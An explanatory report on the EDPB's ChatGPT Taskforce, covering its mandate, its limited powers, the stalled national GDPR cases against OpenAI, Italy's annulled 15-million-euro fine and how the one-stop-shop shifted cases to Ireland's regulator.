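# How effective was the EDPB's ChatGPT Taskforce? Criticisms, defences and the record

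## What was the ChatGPT Taskforce, and what could it do?

The ChatGPT Taskforce was a working group of Europe's privacy regulators. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which those regulators sit, set it up on 13 April 2023 so that they could share information about their investigations of ChatGPT. OpenAI had launched the chatbot less than five months earlier. The taskforce published one report, in May 2024. In February 2025 the EDPB widened the taskforce's scope from ChatGPT to AI enforcement in general. Whether the taskforce did a good job depends a lot on what one thinks its job was, and that depends on how the EU enforces privacy law.

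### How the EU enforces privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law and has applied since May 2018. Organisations need a legal basis for everything they do with personal data (information about identifiable people), and people have the right to see, correct and in some cases erase the data about them. The law also applies to firms outside Europe that offer services to people in the EU, such as a Californian company that offers a chatbot to people in Italy.

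National data protection authorities (DPAs, or "supervisory authorities" in EDPB documents) enforce the GDPR against companies, not a central EU agency. Each country has its own, and Germany has several. A DPA can demand information, order a company to change or stop what it does with data, and fine it up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EDPB's task is to ensure that DPAs in some thirty countries apply the GDPR consistently.

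Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, one lead authority handles a company's cross-border processing. This is the DPA of the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other DPAs concerned, which can object. Many American technology firms have their European headquarters in Dublin, so the lead authority is often Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

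Only a company with an establishment in the EU can have a lead authority, and OpenAI had no such establishment in 2023. Each DPA could therefore open its own case and issue its own order for its own territory without waiting for any other authority.

### From Italy's ban to a written mandate

Italy's DPA, the Garante, was the first to use that freedom. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order became public on 31 March, the date given in Agence Europe's *EDPB announces establishment of task force to promote cooperation and information exchange* (2023). OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. The other DPAs then had to decide whether to follow, and they did not have to reach the same decision.

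Two weeks after the order, the Garante reported on it to the EDPB's plenary, the regular meeting of all the members. The minutes of the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023) record that the members stressed consistency and decided to launch a taskforce to exchange information and foster cooperation on "possible enforcement actions" over ChatGPT. The EDPB's secretariat would gather participants from interested DPAs, so joining was voluntary. The law firm William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* describes the taskforce as comprising every EU authority, which may have become true later but was not required when the taskforce was set up.

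The same minutes record that the members also agreed to prepare a separate mandate on generative AI for one of the EDPB's expert subgroups, the standing groups that draft its guidance. So from the first day, the EDPB planned for the taskforce to deal with the cases against OpenAI and for a subgroup to deal with generative AI as a general topic. General guidance was never the taskforce's main assignment, which is relevant to the criticism that it left the law unclear.

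For nine months the taskforce had little more than that one-sentence brief. On 16 January 2024 the plenary specified the mandate and decided to publish interim results. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) lists three tasks:

- exchange information about the DPAs' dealings with OpenAI and their ongoing enforcement activities concerning ChatGPT;
- help the DPAs coordinate their public communication about that enforcement;
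- "swiftly identify" the issues on which their separate cases needed a common approach.

Even the third task, the most ambitious, was only to list issues, and the taskforce had no power to settle them. The timing was also unlucky, because OpenAI's new Irish establishment made the DPC its lead authority on 15 February 2024, a month after the plenary set out these tasks.

### Powers

The meeting that created the taskforce also shows what the EDPB can do when it has authority to settle a dispute. ChatGPT came up under "any other business", while the main item was Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States. The DPC, as Meta's lead authority, had drafted a decision, but several other DPAs objected and they could not agree. The EDPB (2023) settled the matter with a binding decision, which 27 EU members supported, with one abstaining. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC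 given deadline for decision on Meta*, the dispute was about whether the final ruling had to include a fine, an extra compliance order, or both, and the DPC had at most a month from notification to issue that ruling. In May 2023 the DPC fined Meta 1.2 billion euros.

That was one of three instruments that the GDPR gives the EDPB:

| Instrument | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion (Article 64) | Before certain national measures, or when a DPA, the EDPB's Chair or the European Commission asks about a question of general application | Does not bind directly, but a DPA that departs from it can face a binding decision |
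| Binding decision (Article 65) | Mainly when DPAs object to a lead authority's draft and cannot agree | The DPAs must follow it |
| Urgent opinion or urgent binding decision (Article 66) | When a DPA thinks that people's rights need protection too quickly for the normal procedure | As above, on a timetable of two weeks |

All three belong to the EDPB as a whole. The EDPB explains on its page about its internal structure that members take decisions and adopt documents in plenary, while subgroups and taskforces prepare them. The ChatGPT Taskforce could not fine OpenAI, order it to do anything, or bind the taskforce's own members. Its report offered preliminary views that did not prejudge any DPA's investigation, as the Dutch site PONT Data&Privacy noted in *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024).

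The regulators did have a stronger option, though. The usual route to a binding decision was closed in 2023, because it starts from a lead authority's draft and OpenAI had no lead authority. But any DPA could have asked the EDPB for an Article 64 opinion on the legal questions that ChatGPT raised. The DPC eventually did so, and the EDPB issued its opinion on AI models in December 2024. The taskforce was weak partly because its members, who had considerable powers of their own, chose a forum that left those powers with each of them.

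### What it produced

The ChatGPT Taskforce's known output consists of sessions in which the DPAs compared their cases, a common questionnaire that DPAs could use in their exchanges with OpenAI, and the report, which is dated 23 May 2024 but listed on the EDPB's website under 24 May.

The questionnaire is probably the most underrated of the three. Because there was no lead authority, OpenAI could have received different questions from each country and given answers that nobody could compare. A shared list reduces that problem with very little effort. However, it was optional and included no guidance on what a DPA should do with the answers.

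The taskforce did most of what the plenary had asked in the January 2024 mandate. It exchanged information, although outsiders cannot tell how useful the exchanges were because investigations are confidential. It also identified the issues that needed a common approach and published preliminary views on them. It did so four months after the written mandate and thirteen months after the taskforce was created, so whether it acted "swiftly" depends on which date is used. The evidence is weakest on coordinated communication, where the taskforce's report is the only visible product.

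The taskforce could not deliver the enforcement that critics wanted. noyb, the Vienna-based privacy group founded by Max Schrems, has filed two complaints about false statements ChatGPT made about people, asking for corrective orders and fines that only a data protection authority (DPA) can impose. Critics can reasonably say that Europe's regulators should have produced such results by now, but that criticism applies more to the DPAs, or to their decision to coordinate so loosely, than to how the taskforce performed its assigned tasks.

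### The AI Enforcement Task Force

The extension of February 2025 began much as the taskforce itself had, with an order from the Garante. On 30 January 2025 the Garante told the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot to limit their processing of Italian users' data. Twelve days later the EDPB's members met and compared what each was doing about DeepSeek. The minutes of the EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025) show that they wanted the ChatGPT Taskforce to cover AI enforcement and to be the forum for coordination on DeepSeek. An EDPB spokesperson told Reuters that several DPAs had already started actions and that more might follow (Foo, 2025, *DeepSeek May Face Further Regulatory Actions, EU Privacy Watchdog Says*).

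The members also decided to create a quick response team for urgent and sensitive matters, and specified that the team would not limit any DPA's power to act. EDPB Chair Anu Talus predicted in the press release (EDPB, 2025) that the taskforce and the team would play "a crucial role" in coordinating the DPAs and balancing innovation with data protection.

A month later the plans had become more modest. At the EDPB's *103rd Plenary meeting* (2025), the members adopted the new mandate and renamed the group the "Generative AI enforcement Task Force". The coordinator explained that exchanges should focus on companies with no establishment in the EU or the wider European Economic Area, whose cases fall outside the one-stop-shop. This division of labour makes sense, because those cases have no lead authority to coordinate them. It also means OpenAI, which has an Irish establishment, now falls outside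 the main focus of the group that the EDPB created to deal with ChatGPT. The coordinator promised a report on the group's future work.

The quick response team was slow to start. In March 2025 the members approved a six-month pilot with up to two people from each DPA, and most favoured using a messaging app, subject to a data protection check. By July, according to the minutes of the EDPB's *107th Plenary meeting* (2025), the secretariat was proposing to go ahead by email. The team was meant only to help DPAs reach each other quickly and present a united front, and its planners said explicitly that it would do no substantive work on cases.

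No report, joint investigation or other public result from the widened taskforce is known as of December 2026. The minutes of the EDPB's *106th Plenary meeting* (2025) in June and *108th Plenary meeting* (2025) in September contain no item about it. In December 2025 the Chair reminded members that the taskforce still needed a coordinator, according to that month's minutes (EDPB, 2026). The minutes of the April 2026 plenary, adopted in May (EDPB, 2026), don't mention the taskforce, nor does the EDPB's *Final Minutes 121st meeting* (2026), which covers June. In August 2026 the EDPB's page on its taskforces still listed "preparing a public report" among the group's tasks. There is less evidence for the months after that.

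The taskforce may have done work that the minutes don't record. The EDPB redacts material on investigations, and its annual report for 2025, *Clarity in action* (2026), describes the taskforce as a platform where DPAs exchange information on investigations of companies without a European establishment. The missing coordinator is also weaker evidence of neglect than it first appears, since the EDPB's Cooperation subgroup had no coordinator in April 2026 either. The secretariat had only 47 staff in 2025 and organised more than 500 meetings that year.

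The section on taskforces in the EDPB's annual report lists no output. The same report describes the EDPB's yearly coordinated enforcement action, which in 2025 dealt with the right to erasure. Thirty-two DPAs took part, 764 organisations responded, and a public report with recommendations followed in February 2026. That exercise is also voluntary and its recommendations are also non-binding, so a lack of legal power cannot by itself explain why the taskforce has published so little. Confidentiality explains some of the gap, because live investigations of named companies are harder to publish than a survey, but it does not explain why even a general account of the taskforce's work has yet to appear.

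Europe's regulators continued to work on generative AI in this period, but mostly through other channels. In February 2026 Talus signed a statement on AI-generated imagery along with 60 other authorities. A working group of the Global Privacy Assembly, an international association of privacy regulators, coordinated the statement, according to an EDPB notice republished by Europrivacy, a GDPR certification scheme. In June the Spanish DPA presented findings on third-party trackers in generative AI services under "any other business" at the plenary. In July the EDPB as a whole adopted draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, which are open for comment until 30 October, according to another notice on Europrivacy.

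Companies with an EU establishment deal with their lead authorities. On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that it had been in contact in recent weeks with several global technology companies about AI agents, other personalised tools and the training of the models behind them. In *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026), it describes itself as the lead authority for all of these companies, which places them outside the taskforce's main focus.

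## Was it too slow, and did it lead to any enforcement?

The taskforce took thirteen months to report, which was short compared with the investigations of ChatGPT. Italy's Garante, the quickest of the European authorities, took nineteen months from its first order to a fine. Canada's federal privacy regulator announced its investigation on 4 April 2023 (Ontario Bar Association, *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*) and published findings in May 2026.

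The DPAs' record after the taskforce's report is harder to defend. In the thirty months since, Europe's DPAs have issued only one known final decision on ChatGPT's launch, and a court has annulled it.

### One fine

DPAs in several countries opened investigations in 2023. In *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, the legal scholar Theodore Christakis (2026) writes that no European DPA except the Garante has published a final decision on GDPR violations linked to the period from November 2022 to March 2023. The Cross-Border Data Forum published his paper on 19 March 2026, the day after a Rome court annulled the Garante's 15-million-euro fine. Christakis suggests that OpenAI's new Irish establishment may have "absorbed or frozen" several national cases. Meanwhile, the DPAs kept producing guidance on web scraping and model training, widening the gap between their advice and their enforcement.

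Christakis thinks the regulators had a case. He considers the findings behind the Italian fine difficult to contest, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT in Europe without identifying a legal basis, informing people properly or checking users' ages. But he had doubts about the size of the fine, which was close to the 20 million euros that Clearview AI was fined for mass biometric surveillance. He also suspects that the political mood against regulation may have reached the DPAs, but he gives no direct evidence for this.

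The count covers only published final decisions about the launch period, so it leaves out Italy's order against DeepSeek and any case that a DPA closed quietly. Christakis also wrote before the court's reasons were available. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that the judges ruled only on jurisdiction and didn't examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, so the annulment doesn't clear OpenAI. The count still seems right, since no second decision is publicly known as of December 2026.

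### The other investigations

| Authority | Start | Last known public position |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Emergency order, 30 March 2023 | Fine of November 2024, annulled in March 2026 |
| Spain | Preliminary investigation, 13 April 2023 | No published decision |
| France | At least five complaints; investigation opened in 2023 | No published decision |
| Germany | Investigations by several state DPAs, 2023 | No published decision |
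| Poland | Complaint of 29 August 2023 | Decision promised in May 2025, none known |
| Austria, then Ireland | noyb's complaint of 29 April 2024 | Pending |
| Norway, then Ireland | noyb's complaint of 20 March 2025 | Pending |

Poland is the most informative of the unfinished cases. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik objected to biographical details that ChatGPT had invented about him, and his lawyer accused OpenAI of processing his data unlawfully (Gawronski, 2023, *Complaint against unlawful processing of personal data*). The Polish DPA confirmed within a month that it was investigating (Reuters, 2023, *Poland investigates OpenAI over privacy concerns*). It warned that the case would be "complex" and "not a fast decision", according to CPO Magazine. In May 2025 the authority's president said in an interview that OpenAI would learn the outcome in the coming weeks (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's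 ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*). More than eighteen months later, no published Polish decision against OpenAI is known.

Christakis gives a similar account. Shortly after the Italian fine, a representative of another DPA, which he doesn't name, told him that its decision on OpenAI was ready and would be published very soon. If both accounts are accurate, at least one authority had done most of the work on a decision, and whatever stopped it came late in the process, long after the taskforce had published its views.

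In early April 2023, the Spanish DPA asked the EDPB to make ChatGPT a priority for joint European action (Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro, 2023, *Spain initiates pre-investigative proceedings against OpenAI, owner of ChatGPT*). The Spanish DPA announced its own investigation on the day the EDPB created the taskforce. Less is public about the investigations in France and Germany. A DPA can transfer or drop a case without telling the public, so some of these investigations may have ended.

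### noyb's two complaints

noyb's complaints give a closer view of where the time goes. The first concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024). The company said it could block data on certain prompts, but only by blocking all information about the complainant. It also failed to give him an adequate answer when he asked what data it held on him.

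The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* covers the next nine months:

- **29 April 2024:** noyb files the complaint in Austria.
- **2 May:** The Austrian DPA asks noyb to add to its submissions.
- **23 May:** The DPA attempts conciliation with OpenAI and says that it will send the complaint to Ireland if this fails.
- **29 May:** The DPA tells noyb that it is processing noyb's last message.
- **13 June:** The DPA asks noyb to clarify its request not to apply the one-stop-shop.
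- **22 June:** OpenAI answers the complainant's access request, in noyb's view incompletely.
- **22 July:** The DPA sends a notice on settlement, with two weeks to challenge it, and bars noyb from inspecting a letter from OpenAI.
- **2 August:** The DPA confirms that a document it had called confidential was not.
- **5 August:** noyb makes a further submission on procedure and substance.
- **6 September:** The DPA concludes that it does not have sole jurisdiction.
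- **20 January 2025:** Ireland's DPC moves the complaint to a complaint-handling unit.

Most of these steps are procedural, none is a finding about the birthday, and the log has no later entries. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of its cases, still listed the complaint as pending two years and five months after filing, which would be around October 2026.

The second complaint was about a much more harmful error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself. It described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the invented story included the real number and gender of his children and the name of his home town. noyb complained to the Norwegian DPA on 20 March 2025. The DPA confirmed receipt the same day and sent updates on 22 April and 9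 May. By 30 June the DPC was the lead authority and had sent its own update. noyb still listed the case as pending in late November or early December 2026, one year and eight months after filing.

The Norwegian case reached Ireland in a little over three months, much faster than the Austrian one, but it has not yet led to a decision. The taskforce appears in neither log. Both complaints arrived after OpenAI had gained a lead authority, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is mainly responsible for their current delay, and the Austrian DPA for part of the delay in the Austrian case. The DPC has acted faster on Grok, X's chatbot. In August 2024 it went to the High Court to stop X from training Grok on European users' posts, and by September X had agreed to stop permanently, as Christakis notes. In February 2026 it opened a formal inquiry into sexualised images made with Grok, within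 weeks of the first media reports. It has announced no comparable inquiry into OpenAI.

noyb's direct comment on the taskforce is brief, though people sometimes treat noyb as a critic of it. Under the heading "So far fruitless efforts by the supervisory authorities", noyb mentioned the new taskforce and added that "It remains to be seen where this will lead." It published this with the first complaint, 24 days before the date of the taskforce's report, so "fruitless" referred to the regulators' work in general up to April 2024 and not to the report. An observation that has held up well came the same day from the journalist Meyer (2024), who wrote in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* that the "wheels of GDPR justice are slow to turn".

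### Did authorities wait for the taskforce?

A more serious criticism is that the taskforce itself caused delay, because DPAs held back their decisions until it had finished. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* refers to reports that various DPAs "were waiting for the taskforce to complete its work", but names neither the DPAs nor the reports. Such waiting is plausible, because a regulator that expects a common approach within months has a good reason not to decide first. A DPA that was waiting might not have announced it.

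The dates mostly count against the idea that waiting for the taskforce held up enforcement, though. The Garante told OpenAI in early 2024 that it suspected breaches, months before the taskforce published anything. The Spanish DPA said from the start that its investigation would run in parallel with the European work, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Spanish Data Protection Authority investigation into OpenAI ChatGPT's data processing practices*. If waiting had been the main obstacle, decisions should have followed the report of May 2024, but only Italy's did. The Polish president's announcement of May 2025 and the decision that Christakis heard was ready don't fit the explanation that the DPAs went on waiting because the report was so tentative, although Global Relay does suggest that it fell short of the advice they wanted.

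The taskforce may have had an earlier effect, by making DPAs less inclined to copy Italy's ban. When the taskforce began, Inquirer's *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force* (2023) reported that Germany's data protection commissioner had said Germany could follow Italy. No other European DPA is known to have blocked ChatGPT. The taskforce may be part of the reason, but OpenAI was also fixing what Italy had complained about, which gave other regulators less reason to act urgently.

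The EDPB's members slowed the taskforce's work on other chatbots. About a year after the taskforce was set up, they voted 18 to 12 against extending its remit to other generative AI tools, according to the Business Post's *EU data regulators split on proposal to expand powers of ‘ChatGPT taskforce’*. They extended it only after DeepSeek appeared in early 2025.

### Who changed ChatGPT?

Defenders of the regulators can point to changes in the product rather than fines. Christakis writes that within weeks of Italy's ban, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way for people to opt out of having their data used for training, and an age check. He argues that the wider European investigations and the taskforce's work also "undoubtedly contributed" to the pressure that led AI companies to establish themselves in Europe, appoint data protection officers and publish European privacy policies. He thinks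 the companies would not have done any of this voluntarily.

Italy deserves almost all the credit for the product changes. The Garante set out its conditions on 11 April 2023, two days before the EDPB created the taskforce. They included letting users and non-users object to the processing of their data and have false statements about them corrected. The regulator said it would lift its order if OpenAI met the conditions, and "only in that case", Gizmodo reported. OpenAI said it would work with the regulator. It also added a form for people to request the removal of their personal data, one of the changes that 5 Essex Chambers' *First GDPR compliance report by the European ‘ChatGPT Taskforce’* (2024) connects with the return of the service. This is good evidence that a regulator can change a product quickly, but the Garante acted alone and had a binding order. The taskforce could at most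 have discouraged OpenAI from undoing the changes later.

It is less clear whether regulators influenced OpenAI's establishment in Europe. OpenAI incorporated its Irish company on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order and almost three weeks before the taskforce existed, so neither can have prompted the incorporation. But making the company responsible for European users' data was much harder than incorporating it, and OpenAI did not complete that change until February 2024. Pressure from regulators could have sped it up.

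OpenAI also had an obvious business reason to move, since it would come under the one-stop-shop. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* gave this explanation and compared the move with those of Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok. This is compatible with Christakis's explanation, because a company has more to gain from a single regulator when many are investigating it. But if the DPAs did push OpenAI towards Ireland, they also put it out of reach of most of their own orders, so it is hard to count the move as a success for them.

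### Canada's joint investigation

A Canadian investigation shows what regulators could establish about ChatGPT over a similar period. The federal regulator began with a single complaint in April 2023. In May it closed that complaint and opened a joint investigation with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, to pool expertise and avoid duplicating work. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the team interviewed OpenAI employees, including at the company's San Francisco headquarters, and tested ChatGPT in a laboratory from November 2023 to May 2024. The regulators then sent OpenAI preliminary findings and discussed remedies before publishing their report on 6 May 2026.

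The Canadian regulators were not faster, as they were still finishing their tests when the taskforce published its preliminary views in May 2024. But after three years they had findings, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) sets out. All four regulators found that OpenAI had collected too much personal data from the internet to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had failed to give people adequate ways to access, correct and delete their data. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators also found that OpenAI lacked valid consent and had never assessed how accurate ChatGPT's statements about people were. Quebec applied different rules on consent and made no finding on accuracy.

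The remedies are commitments with deadlines, not fines. OpenAI has three months to warn people who use ChatGPT without logging in that it may review and train on their chats. It has six months to make its data exports easier to read and to test a safeguard for the children of public figures. It must report every quarter until it has met all its commitments. OpenAI also told the regulators that it had built a filter to mask names, phone numbers and other personal data before training.

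It is uncertain how much of this the investigation caused. OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings, and some of the improvements it listed, such as web search, had obvious commercial value anyway. The commitments with deadlines are easier to credit to the regulators, because OpenAI made them in talks about the regulators' remaining concerns. The regulators disagreed on whether all this was enough. The federal office declared the matter conditionally resolved. Alberta and British Columbia did not, because their laws require consent that OpenAI cannot obtain for scraped data. Quebec left consent and retention unresolved.

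Regulators can publish detailed findings without binding powers, as Canada's federal regulator, which can only make recommendations, and the EDPB's survey on the right to erasure both show. But such findings require an investigation. The four Canadian regulators conducted one together, while the taskforce's members compared separate national cases. The GDPR also allows joint investigations (Article 62), but the DPAs are not known to have conducted one into OpenAI. That would have been harder with some thirty authorities than with four, although a few could have gone ahead without the rest.

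Canada's findings also came late. OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, before the regulators published. But OpenAI told them about a change that bears directly on noyb's first complaint. In 2024 the company said it couldn't block a public figure's false birthday without blocking everything else about him. It now has a tool that blocks individual details about a public figure and leaves the rest available. The DPC has not yet announced whether that would satisfy the GDPR.

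## Did the one-stop-shop undermine coordinated action?

The one-stop-shop undermined coordinated action to some extent. Once OpenAI came under it in February 2024, the DPAs that had been comparing their cases lost the power to finish at least some of them, and Ireland's DPC has not announced a decision or a formal inquiry in their place. But the one-stop-shop is also a way for regulators to coordinate, and it is stronger than the taskforce because it can end in a decision that binds every DPA, though Ireland has to start the process.

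### What changed on 15 February 2024

On 15 February 2024 the DPC formally told OpenAI that it recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's establishment in the EU. The Irish company was almost eleven months old by then. But as PPC Land explains, an establishment under the GDPR has to carry out real activity through stable arrangements, so registering a company is not enough.

The recognition made the DPC the lead authority for OpenAI's cross-border processing. The other DPAs could then act alone only if a matter substantially affected people in just one country, if they needed urgent temporary measures, or if the DPC declined to take a case.

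The GDPR has no rule for cases that are already open when a company gets its first EU establishment. The taskforce divided these cases by type of infringement in paragraph 8 of its report and its footnotes. Under the footnote Christakis quotes, pending proceedings "should be transferred" to the lead authority if they concern infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature". The national DPAs kept the cases about infringements that had already ended, and would continue to coordinate them in the taskforce.

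The terms come from the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority*. A continuing infringement is one act or omission that lasts for some time, while a continuous one consists of several similar acts over a period. For example, a company that leaves a defective privacy notice online for a year commits a continuing infringement. If it misses the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach, the infringement is arguably complete when the deadline passes.

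After February 2024, the taskforce was mainly a forum for old cases. That was a reasonable compromise, since some DPAs had already spent most of a year on them, but it depended on a distinction that the Court of Rome later rejected in OpenAI's case.

### Italy's fine

The Garante was the only authority to finish. On 26 January 2024, 20 days before the DPC became lead authority, it formally notified OpenAI of the suspected breaches. OpenAI replied in writing in March and at a hearing in April. The Garante adopted its decision on 2 November and announced it on 20 December. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the first-instance court that heard OpenAI's appeal, lists five findings:

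- OpenAI did not notify the Garante of a data breach on 20 March 2023.
- It could not show that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it began to process personal data.
- Its privacy policy did not inform people properly.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It did not carry out the information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

The breach had prompted the investigation. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a bug showed users the titles of other people's chats. It could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards.

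The Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. It also divided the case much as the taskforce's report had suggested, deciding part of it and leaving the rest to the DPC. The Garante announced in *Chatgpt, the italian data protection authority closes the preliminary investigation* (2024) that it had sent the files to the DPC, which could investigate any infringements still continuing when OpenAI's European establishment opened.

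It is debatable whether it divided them correctly. A chatbot that runs for months without an age check looks a lot like a continuing infringement. OpenAI argued similarly in court that, even on the Garante's own account, the infringements were continuing and the case therefore belonged in Ireland.

OpenAI's appeal automatically suspended the campaign order. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, which it did in May. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the entire decision. Its reasons became public on 28 May, according to PPC Land (2026).

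### Why the court annulled it

OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, but the judge, Damiana Colla, decided only the first, which was that the Garante was no longer competent. She accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024 but held that it should have handed the case over as soon as the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish establishment. She made no finding on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

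The judge relied mainly on the EDPB's 2019 opinion. The French and Swedish DPAs had asked when a regulator's competence becomes fixed, suggesting several moments from the arrival of a complaint to the final decision. The EDPB chose the final decision. It added that if a company creates its first EU establishment during a case, "every pending proceeding" moves to the new lead authority. The opinion is not binding law, but she treated it as authoritative guidance on points the GDPR does not address.

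The Garante argued that completed infringements stayed with the authority already handling them. It relied on another paragraph of the same opinion, in which the EDPB wrote that the questions "mainly relate to" continuing and continuous infringements. The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". She read the paragraph as an observation that long infringements are more likely to overlap with a change of establishment.

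She also objected that if competence depended on the type of infringement, a court would have to examine the merits of a case before it could say which regulator was allowed to decide it. A company accused of several infringements could also face several authorities over the same product, as OpenAI did after the Garante sent only part of its case to Ireland.

The Garante also argued that the rules in force at the time of the infringement should apply. The judge replied that the facts had changed but the rules had not. In support, she noted that other DPAs had given up their own cases about the same alleged infringements and sent their files to Ireland.

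The practical difference between the two approaches is narrow but decisive for ChatGPT's launch:

| Infringement | Who decides under the taskforce's report | Who decides under the Rome judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Began after 15 February 2024 | Ireland | Ireland |
| Began earlier and was still continuing | Ireland | Ireland |
| Ended earlier, no final decision by that date | The national DPA | Ireland |

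The wording of the opinion mostly supports the judge, since "every pending proceeding" is hard to read as "some pending proceedings". But the EDPB explained its use of "mainly" by saying that an infringement has to last for some time for a change of establishment to occur during it. This suggests that the EDPB was not thinking of cases like a single missed notification, where the infringement ended long before the company moved.

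Theodore Christakis and the Italian data protection lawyer Giulio Monga find the ruling unpersuasive. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), they argue that whether an infringement is over should determine who can act, and that the court erased the distinction between completed and ongoing infringements without examining it. That is a little harsh, because the judge gave reasons for rejecting the distinction. However, she didn't examine which of the Garante's findings concerned completed infringements.

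### What the ruling means for the taskforce

If the Rome court is right, the taskforce had no basis to keep coordinating national cases against OpenAI. Every case still open on 15 February 2024 should have gone to Ireland, apart from the few covered by an exception. When the taskforce published its report three months later, most of its members would no longer have had the power to decide the cases they were comparing.

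The judgment does not mention the taskforce's report, which apparently carried no weight. The judge used an older EDPB document to reject the division that the report had described. A report of preliminary views could hardly have bound her, but the ruling shows how little the report protected a DPA that acted in line with it.

The taskforce's members do not seem to have followed a common approach either. Some sent their files to Ireland, the Garante sent only part of its case, and the Polish DPA was still promising its own decision in May 2025. One of the most important questions for the taskforce to settle was who could decide the old cases, and its members could have asked the EDPB for a formal opinion. The French and Swedish DPAs had requested one on 30 April 2019 and received it ten weeks later. No similar request by the taskforce's members is known, but with one in early 2024, the Garante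 could have found out whether it could decide its case before spending another nine months on the decision.

The ruling comes from a single first-instance judge and does not bind courts in other countries. The judge made each side pay its own costs, partly because the questions were new. In June 2026 PPC Land wrote that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court, and it is unclear whether it has done so. Christakis and Monga think the question may need to go to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would apply in every member state.

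Until then, the ruling could matter more for the taskforce's future cases than for OpenAI. The widened taskforce is meant to focus on companies with no EU establishment. On the Rome court's reasoning, such a company can take its open cases away from the taskforce's members by opening a genuine establishment before they reach a decision. Christakis and Monga give the example of DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating. If it established itself in one EU country a month before the first fine, that fine and all the pending cases would fall.

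The EDPB's opinion requires the company to prove that its establishment is real and lasting, and tells DPAs to check this so that companies cannot simply pick a regulator. Moving also gives the company a regulator that can enforce decisions against it locally, which is much harder when a company has no presence in Europe. But the judgment records no dispute about whether OpenAI's Irish establishment was genuine, so the Italian case did not show how well the check on establishment works.

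### Can Ireland decide the old cases?

The law firm ADVANT Nctm writes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the case file passes to the DPC with the alleged infringements intact, and that the DPC will presumably take them up.

Christakis and Monga doubt that this is legally possible. They argue that a lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. If they are right, the Garante no longer has the case and no other authority can take it. This "enforcement vacuum", as they call it, would cover the launch period in every EU country.

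The EDPB's opinion gives fairly good support for Ireland's power to decide a transferred case. It provides that the proceeding "will continue" under the new lead authority, that the earlier authority's acts remain valid, and that the new authority can use the evidence. It would be strange to transfer a case to a regulator that had no power to decide it. But the opinion does not discuss conduct that ended before the company had any establishment, and OpenAI would probably contest a fine for that period. Whether the DPC could impose such a fine will remain unclear unless it brings a case.

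There is no public sign that the Data Protection Commission (DPC) is conducting a formal inquiry into ChatGPT's launch. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists three new inquiries announced that year, into children's health records at a Dublin hospital, TikTok's transfers of data to China, and X's use of Europeans' data to train AI models. None concerns OpenAI, and no inquiry into the company is known to have followed in 2026. The DPC has noyb's two complaints and may be examining OpenAI informally, but neither is a formal inquiry into the launch.

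### The criticism of Ireland

Critics think companies choose Dublin because enforcement there is weak. When OpenAI moved, CPO Magazine wrote that the DPC had a reputation for lenient penalties and very slow investigations, although it cited favourable taxes as a major reason technology companies go there. PPC Land reports that Germany, France, Spain and Italy have formally expressed concerns about Ireland's enforcement record. It adds that the EU's General Court ruled against the DPC in January 2025 over its refusal to investigate a complaint about Meta's data practices. The complaint dated from 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply.

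Lawyers now treat the choice of regulator as part of a company's strategy. ADVANT Nctm tells AI companies that the country of establishment, and how quickly they obtain recognition there, are "a strategic lever for risk management". Companies therefore have a reason to consider enforcement when deciding where to establish themselves. This doesn't prove that OpenAI chose Ireland to avoid enforcement, and the Rome court made no finding about OpenAI's motives.

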